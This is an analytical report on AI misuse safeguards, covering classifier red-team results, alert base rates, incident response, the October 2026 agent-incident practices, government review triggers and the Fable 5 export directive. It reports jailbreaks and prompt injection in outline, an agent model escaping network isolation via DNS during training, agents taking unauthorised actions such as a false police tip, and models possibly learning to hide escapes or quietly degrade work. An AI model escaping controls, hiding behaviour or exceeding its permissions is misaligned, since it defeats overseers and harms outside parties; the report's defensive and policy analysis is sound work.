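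Anthropic published unusually detailed results for its classifiers in January 2026. The table compares four versions of its system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Serious failures found | Red-team attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing overhead (older pair = 100) |
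|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic built the last system for production use. Its probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% to the classifier that uses more compute. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

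Cunningham and colleagues describe this system as the most robust of the four, but the failure counts are too small to be sure. One failure in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the older pair's measured rate of 0.019. The evidence that the new system uses less compute is much firmer. The 3.5% is a share of the older pair's overhead, not of the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers increased compute by 23%. If the older pair in the table added the same amount, the new system would add about 0.8%.

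The refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifier logged the requests it would have refused but did not block them. Some of those requests were probably harmful, so the classifier would have refused at most 0.05% of harmless traffic. This average can hide higher refusal rates for particular users. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

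Anthropic's results show less clearly what share of harmful requests the whole system catches. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with red-teamers, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. The red-teamers had been working against other defences, so they couldn't adapt their attacks to the probe. Some successful attacks also make the model less accurate. Two methods that beat the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Providers can't rely on that loss, since Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

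### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms and 95 correct flags.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,095 |

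Only 95 of the 1,095 alerts, or about 9%, are real. At five minutes per alert, a person would need 91 hours to review them all. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add just five real alerts, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 195 alerts, nearly half of them real.

A second check can increase the share of alerts that are real. If it keeps 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, reviewers get about 140 alerts, of which 64% are real. However, the two checks together miss ten harmful requests instead of five.

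*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting the alarm threshold using only harmless traffic, because a provider can measure the false-alarm rate without knowing how common misuse is. It also notes that if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 0.5% of harmless sessions, any threshold that flags anything will have a false-alarm rate of at least 0.5%. To get a lower rate, the provider would need a monitor with finer scores or one that makes fewer confident mistakes.

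### From an alert to an incident report

After release, a provider has to decide how to respond to alerts. If the maintenance agent's monitor flags a session in which the agent tried to log in to another company's server, the provider needs all of its records: the customer's request, the agent's steps, its network connections and the account's history. A log of network traffic alone would show the login attempt but not what led to it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this problem. Ordinary security monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

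A reviewer first has to find out what caused the attempt, because the remedy depends on it. If the customer asked for it, the provider can suspend the account. If a malicious web page prompted the agent, the customer is a victim, so the provider should leave the account active, block the page and look for other sessions that visited it. If nobody told the agent to do it, the same thing could happen in any customer's session, so the provider may have to restrict that version of the agent for everyone.

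The Frontier Model Forum describes responses that escalate with the severity of the threat, from blocking a reply or ending a session to contacting law enforcement. Blocking one reply is easy to reverse, so a provider can leave it to software. Closing an account is harder to justify on an alert alone when about ten out of eleven alerts are false. Eslamimehr argues that a classifier can detect risky content but can't establish what a person intended, so action against a person needs corroboration and independently authorised human review. Human reviewers are better at ambiguous cases, but they are slow and may see private information.

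Stopping an agent can take more than closing its session. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop, an agent may be connected to several tools and services, and isolating one machine may leave the other connections open. The provider may also have to cancel the passwords and access tokens the agent used.

If the fault lies in the deployment, the provider can go back to an earlier version, but only if it knows exactly what it is restoring. Eslamimehr proposes a signed record for every release that lists the test results, risk limits, access controls, monitoring, rollback plan, approval and expiry date. Restoring the old model without the rest of its configuration could make things worse, because nobody has tested the older model with the newer tools. A rollback also won't help against a jailbreak that works on both versions.

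The last step is to tell people outside the company. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to a designated authority from the ongoing sharing of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Even when no law requires a report, telling other providers about a new jailbreak technique can help them defend against it.

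Recent delays in detecting and disclosing incidents have been long. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving Gemini. The article is an opinion piece by an executive at Mitiga, a security company that may benefit from concern about such incidents. But the delays are long enough that a provider should set deadlines for detection and notification and track whether it meets them.

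### What to test again after a change

A safeguard test covers one deployment configuration, and providers change configurations often. A full retest after every update would be expensive, so providers need to work out which results each update could affect.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Trained refusals, and probes that read the old model's internal calculations | Refusals, probes and the combined system |
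| New tool or wider permissions | The limit on what a successful attack can do | Attacks that use the tool, the monitor's coverage and the means of shutting the agent down |
| New group of users | The false-alarm rate and the share of alerts that are real | The threshold, on requests typical of the new users |
| New filter or threshold | The earlier balance between missed attacks and wrong refusals | The filter alone, then the combined system |
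| New published attack | The claim that known attacks fail | The new attack and close variations on it |

A new model can be safer in one area and less safe in another. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. If xAI had retested only biology, it would have concluded that the update was an improvement.

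New tools can create problems that earlier tests could not find. Once the maintenance agent can send email, for example, a hidden instruction on a web page could make it send a customer's passwords to a stranger. The filter's earlier results are still accurate for the attacks they covered, but the provider has no results yet for this one.

A change of users can change the share of alerts that are false, even if the filter works as before. If only one request in a million from a vetted group is harmful, the filter in the earlier example raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real alert. Security engineers also write many harmless requests that look like attacks, so the false-alarm rate may rise too. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors that read a model's internal state and tests whether thresholds set on curated examples still hold on traffic resembling a real deployment's. Its main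 comparisons allow false alarms on 5% of harmless requests, with a stricter 1% setting because false alarms take up analysts' time. Even 1% is ten times the rate in the earlier example and would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million requests.

### The October 2026 practices for incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable AI agents. The document concentrates on training and evaluation. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA, explained that it is particularly for agents that companies haven't yet deployed, including those with reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but they deal less with the problems of running a public chatbot.

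The agencies use the US government's new term, super intelligence (SI), and define an "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, this is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal jailbreaks the maintenance agent, or a web page tricks it into an attack, the definition does not cover the event and the provider has to use its ordinary security procedures.

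OpenAI's DNS incident of 20 September, in which a model in training got around its network isolation, appears to fit the definition. It happened less than four weeks before the agencies published the practices, and it is a good case for following their five stages.

To prepare, a company limits the agent's network access to a short list of approved addresses and routes the traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell companies to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, so a company should check for flaws like the one in OpenAI's DNS before training starts. Senior leadership has to be satisfied with the risk before a run begins.

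Detection requires monitors on the model, its harness, the host machine and the network. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches something outside its intended bounds. The company has to keep the agent away from the monitors and their logs, and test the monitors by attacking them. If the monitor is itself a model, the text it reads might contain an attack on it.

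When an alarm sounds, the company automatically stops the affected run and pauses similar agents. It keeps the model's weights, checkpoints, logs and any actions the system rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so a company that deletes these records may never reproduce what happened. Investigators check the key facts themselves and use models from a different family for a second analysis, presumably because a related model could share the first one's faults.

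Before restarting, the company rebuilds the system from versions it has verified and confirms that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded steps. For OpenAI, that would have meant confirming that the DNS route was closed and that a new attempt to use it would raise an alarm.

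Recovery is harder when the incident happened during training. If the model earned a reward after escaping its network limits, further training on that run could reinforce the escape. If the company penalises only the escapes it detects, the model may learn to hide them. The agencies therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. Designing such procedures is still a difficult research problem.

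Finally, the company notifies anyone whose systems the agent compromised, meets its legal reporting duties, voluntarily shares details with NIST and the NSA, and informs the public where appropriate. The Mitiga executive objects that the practices serve the companies running the agents and offer little to the organisations that agents break into. By the article's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half had reached an outside party. The practices require some attention to victims, including those that weren't the agent's final target, but a hospital whose server an agent has entered still needs its own logs and plan.

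NIST may fill part of the gap for deployed systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute plans to update its main incident-response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended harmful actions. The second part would be more relevant to a public chatbot or a customer's agent than the October practices are.

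### How to tell whether a safeguard worked

A provider can handle every alert well and still not know whether its safeguards reduce harm. To find out, it should decide what would count as success before it introduces a safeguard. For a new filter on the maintenance agent, the main outcome could be the share of attacks that end in a working exploit, and the second could be the share of harmless requests the filter blocks. If the provider chose the outcomes afterwards, it could report whichever one had improved.

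The provider can then introduce the filter in stages. If it picks half of the customer organisations at random to get the filter first, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the filter. Attackers can distort this comparison by switching to accounts without the filter. For example, if each group started with 50 attackers and 20 switched, the provider would count 57% fewer attackers in the group with the filter (30 compared with 70), although the total hadn't changed.

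Comparing results before and after the change avoids that problem if every account gets the filter at once. But the model, its users and the attackers may change in the same period, and the result depends on the starting point. For example, Anthropic's new system refused 0.05% of traffic, which is less than one-seventh of the 0.38% it reported for its 2025 classifiers but about two-thirds of the 0.073% for the older pair in its own table.

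Better detection can also make a successful safeguard look like a failure. Suppose misuse falls from 100 cases a month to 70, while the share that the provider detects rises from 50% to 90%. Recorded cases would rise from 50 to 63, and a provider that judged the safeguard by that count would conclude that misuse had increased.

The provider can solve this by planting attacks of its own. Since it knows how many it sent, it can calculate the catch rate before and after the change, separately for each group in a staged rollout. The planted attacks have to resemble real ones, so the provider must update them as attackers change their methods. Reading a random sample of traffic won't work, because missed attacks are so rare. In the earlier example, the filter misses five harmful requests in a million, so reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged requests would have about a 5% chance of finding even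 one.

Planted attacks can't measure deterrence, because people who give up before sending a request or go to another provider leave no record. Timm and colleagues warn that people who fail with one model may look for another that will help them. Misuse of one provider's models could then fall while total harm stayed the same, so the provider would also need reports from victims, investigators and other companies.

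Anthropic measured its classifier against paid attackers and on real traffic, and FAR.AI measured how easily its own attacks got through, but neither measured whether fewer people were harmed. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

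The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to estimate residual risk by combining test results with expert judgements of how many attackers there are, what resources they have and how long they would keep trying. For now, a provider using the break-even rule has to use a similar method to estimate r, the share of the loss that a safeguard prevents. It can vary the assumptions about attackers to see which would change its decision, and collect better evidence on those first.

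## What governments can require

Most of the testing and monitoring described so far is voluntary. To make any of it compulsory, a government has to define which companies or models it applies to, and it usually can't do that by ranking providers. Existing laws and proposals rely on four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What somebody has to establish | Does it need a ranking of providers? | Main weakness |
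|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many calculations went into training | No | Says little about what the model can do |
| Revenue | How much the company earned | No | Misses small companies with dangerous models |
| Measured capability | Whether the model can do something dangerous | Only if the threshold depends on other models | A weak test can miss the ability |
| Incident | What the model did | No | Comes after something has gone wrong |

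### Training compute and revenue

A developer can estimate training compute in advance. The usual approximation for a language model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the threshold of 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below the threshold of 10^26 in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. With twice as much text, the model would exceed both thresholds.

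A compute threshold doesn't depend on rivals' models, so developers can't escape the duty to test by disputing a benchmark. But compute only measures the work that went into a model, and a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold can miss models as capable as those it once covered. Governments can reasonably use compute to decide who must test, but they shouldn't rely on it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

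Revenue thresholds spare companies that can't afford the paperwork. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that pass the compute threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. Utah's failed HB 286 used nearly the same combination, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But a company with little revenue can still publish the weights of a dangerous model.

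California requires these large developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside assessors were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an auditor or wait for state approval. A company could comply without any outside testing, as long as it disclosed that. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

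### The EU's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the European Commission could only use the definition directly by comparing providers' models. The Act's compute threshold mostly avoids the need for this comparison. Once training passes 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the provider thinks its model is an exception, it has to make that case itself.

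Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. Each duty concerns the provider's own model. Providers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's shortcut for "similarly safe" models is one of the few places where a comparison with another model can reduce a provider's work.

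Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to let it test a model, a power UK AISI lacks.

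The EU doesn't approve models before release. A provider decides for itself that its safeguards are adequate, and the Commission can challenge that decision later, which is too late if the provider has already published the weights.

### The US order of June 2026

The United States chose measured cyber capability as its trigger. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.

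The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The order's period of up to 30 days ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but a developer could offer much less because the order sets only a maximum. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

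Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But that limit applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

Developers can refuse to share a model but not to have it labeled. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the NSA decides through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order attaches no penalty or duty to the label, and the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn that its model was labeled. Still, a company that refused to share a model the NSA considered dangerous would risk the government acting against it in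 other ways.

The choice of agency also matters. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian standards body such as NIST. The NSA knows more than most about attacking networks, which should make its tests harder. But it also has a professional interest in powerful hacking tools and much less experience explaining its decisions to the companies they affect.

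The NSA can apply a capability threshold without ranking providers. For example, it could test whether each model, assessed on its own, can take over a certain kind of defended network. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it works like this or moves with the best models. According to Semafor's summary of a Politico report, sources said the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. If that is right, somebody has to decide which products are top-tier, which again requires comparing them. A cheaper model could also cross a dangerous threshold without being among the best.

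The NSA's benchmark can fail in the same ways as any other capability test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. They could re-run a sample of the tests with a different harness. The agencies would still make the final decision, and the tests would stay secret.

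### The unpublished framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported official confirmation on 3 August that the White House had completed the framework. The White House said it would keep the contents secret, and it had still not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview, in which he called the process "productive".

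The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and a coalition of groups from the left and right each asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also objects on competition grounds, because the large companies had seen the framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that knows the threshold for review can prepare for a review or plan its releases around one, while a smaller developer has to guess what the threshold is.

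The case for secrecy is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Semafor's columnist argues that the framework's real use is to let the government learn what new models can do before others find out. That knowledge could help with attack and defence, so the government would want to keep it private anyway. On this view, nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and publishing the process would not change that. There is also a practical reason to hide the test itself, because a developer that had the questions could train on them, and an attacker could learn which skills the government worries about most.

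These reasons justify secret tests much better than a secret trigger for review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and points to export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels at which its rules applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the level of compute or the kind of automated attack that triggers a review. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified US threshold with the EU's public criteria.

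A public trigger would have to be fairly rough, because a precise one could reveal the test. Some models that meet it might therefore turn out to be harmless, but a short review that clears them does less damage than leaving developers unsure whether the rule applies to them.

### The directive on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. Three days later, it received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers.

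The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a certain codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

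A US official confirmed that the directive existed, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of its kind. The government published neither the directive nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters about chips for China, but never one that covered every foreign national in the world.

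Almost all the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product restored. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration, and all of them did, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

This argument compares models without ranking them. Anthropic needed to show only that attackers could already get this particular help elsewhere, not that Fable was weaker or safer than GPT-5.5. In the break-even rule, the availability of that help elsewhere makes s, the share of the prevented harm that attackers would cause anyway, close to one for the reported behaviour. An independent team with the Amazon report could check the claim in a few days.

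Anthropic's tests don't show whether somebody could have extended the technique to the more dangerous work that other models couldn't do. That was a legitimate concern, since Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anthropic reported that testers, including UK AISI, had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Their failure makes such an extension less likely but doesn't rule it out.

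Even if the danger was real, the directive was poorly suited to it, because it would have cut off a foreign engineer defending a hospital while an American criminal could have kept access. A targeted filter, which Anthropic eventually added, would have interrupted the harm more directly.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter didn't mention Fable. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

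Staff from the government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that its directive treated as inadequate. A published assessment from the centre would show whether Anthropic described their view fairly.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. These commitments resemble what the June order asks developers to do voluntarily, but Anthropic made them after an export ban.

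Just Security reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. This is hard to confirm or rule out without published reasons. A rule that specified the dangerous ability would have applied to every model with that ability, including GPT-5.5 if Anthropic's test results are correct.

### A standard for jailbreaks

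Governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. Anthropic said in June that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no provider could release a frontier model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has started to draft a scale based on four criteria. Anthropic didn't publish scores for the Amazon finding, so the last column is an estimate based on its account of the case.

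| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives far more help than existing tools | Low, since other models could do the same |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Low, as far as anyone has shown |
| Ease of use in an attack | It works within a try or two | Probably high, since the request was simple |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known | Rising once the press had described it |

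A jailbreak that is easy and well known does little harm if it unlocks no new capability, but a simple average of the criteria would hide this reason for the low risk. A sensible rule would put capability gain first and use the other criteria to decide how fast to respond. Testers can measure the gain by comparing the model's results with those of widely available tools on the same task, which is far easier than ranking whole models. The companies drafting the scale will also be subject to it, so a government that adopts it should have somebody else assign the scores.

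### GPT-5.6 and the choice of users

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that summer in a two-week gated rollout. De Mooy lists it with the Fable shutdown as an example of how the government's process worked before the framework was complete. She says the process had no published criteria, set timelines or legal basis, and relied on government pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The government also hasn't published how it selected the organisations approved for early access.

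A staged release is much more useful if somebody says in advance what would end each stage. In this case, outsiders can't tell whether the two weeks uncovered a fault, gave defenders time to prepare or simply ran out. The informality also makes the request hard to contest, because a company that agrees to it has no decision to appeal, whereas Anthropic could at least point to a directive, a date and a department.

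The government continued to influence who gets a model after the Fable case. Newsday reported that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for US organisations that the federal government had approved. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. The June order provides for such cooperation by inviting developers to choose trusted partners together with the government.

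Section 3(c) still says that none of this is a licence. But if a provider waits for officials to approve each group of customers, the government has much of the influence it would have under a licensing system, without having to publish conditions or allow appeals.

Officials have information that a provider lacks, such as which power companies are under attack and which applicants have ties to a hostile state. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes keeping the partnership but having NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital network could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could ask which condition it had failed. Such criteria would also make it harder to favour a company for its political connections. Because they concern the users, the government could apply them without knowing whose model is best.

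### Duties after an incident

An incident trigger depends on what a model did, so officials don't need to predict its abilities. Reporting deadlines vary widely.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
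| Utah's failed bill | 15 days |

These deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident, so they would have done little about the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A reporting duty works better alongside a duty to monitor, because a company that doesn't monitor its models will find few incidents to report.

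For the same reason, the number of reports is a poor way to compare providers. If two companies each have 100 incidents a year, and one detects 80 while the other detects 20, the one with better monitoring would look four times as dangerous. Regulators or journalists who rank companies by this count would reward poor monitoring.

How a law defines an incident also matters. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October cover more than hacking. National Law Review lists examples such as unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and the manipulation of physical machinery. A law limited to cyberattacks or deaths would miss many of these.

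Federal rules may become mandatory. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force that has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the group is considering compulsory incident reports. As an example, Clayton cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites.

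### Audits and the next Congress

For now, the federal government relies on companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor models in training and deployment, to have an internal team check the controls, and to accept outside audits. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce them in court.

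CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

Four weeks is enough time to hire an auditor but not to complete much of an audit. The dates also don't determine what the auditor may see, which affects whether it can reproduce the company's tests. Each company will choose its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The government could make the audits more useful by asking for a public statement of each auditor's access, fees and right to publish.

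Congress is considering several stronger proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill covering developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. She hasn't released the full text.

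Under the original clause, a weak federal audit rule could have prevented any state from adopting a stronger one. The revision would make the federal rule a minimum. The tech industry prefers a single national standard, and companies have a reasonable complaint if each state requires the same facts in a different format. Congress could require one common report and still let states ask for stronger testing.

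The administration has also opposed strong state rules. In February, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect the states to move faster than Congress, where committee leaders are already competing over who will handle AI. Unless the outgoing Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in its last weeks, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

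## What safeguards cost and who pays

The company or official who chooses a safeguard usually bears only part of the burden it creates. Anthropic pays for the computers that run its filters, but a security engineer loses time when a filter refuses her work, and a hospital suffers if nobody finds the flaw she was looking for. The cost C in the break-even rule should include all of these expenses and losses. A provider that counts only its own expenses will adopt some restrictions that do more harm to other people than they prevent.

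| Who pays | What they pay | Example of a measured figure |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Staff, computing, delayed sales | Up to $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing |
| Legitimate user | Refusals, waiting, giving up anonymity | Anthropic's newest classifier would refuse 0.05% of traffic |
| Excluded user | Defensive or scientific work that doesn't happen | A gap of about 36 disclosed flaws per firm per month |
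| Evaluator | Staff, computing | $168 to $429 in model use for one solved run of a cyber range |
| Public | Concentrated access, less competition | $12.50 for a task that a cheaper rival does for $0.28 |

The Glasswing figure is a maximum and comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which also reports $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. Delayed sales can cost a provider more. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. If a new model would have raised that by 5%, a six-week delay would postpone about $375 million in sales. The 5% is a guess, and the provider would permanently lose only the sales to customers who leave rather than wait.

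Refusals are rare on average, but they mostly affect people whose honest work resembles an attack. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe this from their experience at Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing. They can plan around a model that openly refuses security work, but they find it worse when a model quietly stops doing a task well and they can't tell why, because a customer may then trust a review that missed something. This is one vendor's account. A provider could avoid the problem by telling users whenever a safeguard has changed an answer.

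Running the model can be a small part of an evaluator's costs. The table's figures, from Help Net Security, are the median costs for two models on the Zero Energy range. They leave out the work of building the range, which UK AISI did with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The provider's staff may also have little experience of setting up secure access for outsiders. Charnock and colleagues suggest that providers and evaluators follow a common standard, so that they spend less time negotiating terms, and that the provider appoint one person to coordinate the work.

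The public's cost is the hardest to measure, but prices give some idea of it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of tasks that two models both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash plans to keep sensitive tasks with a US provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models. A rule that removed the cheaper models would raise the cost of that routine work, most of which is harmless.

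### Defenders outside the trusted group

Criminals also attack organisations outside trusted-access programmes, so these organisations may face attackers who use AI while their own staff work with weaker tools.

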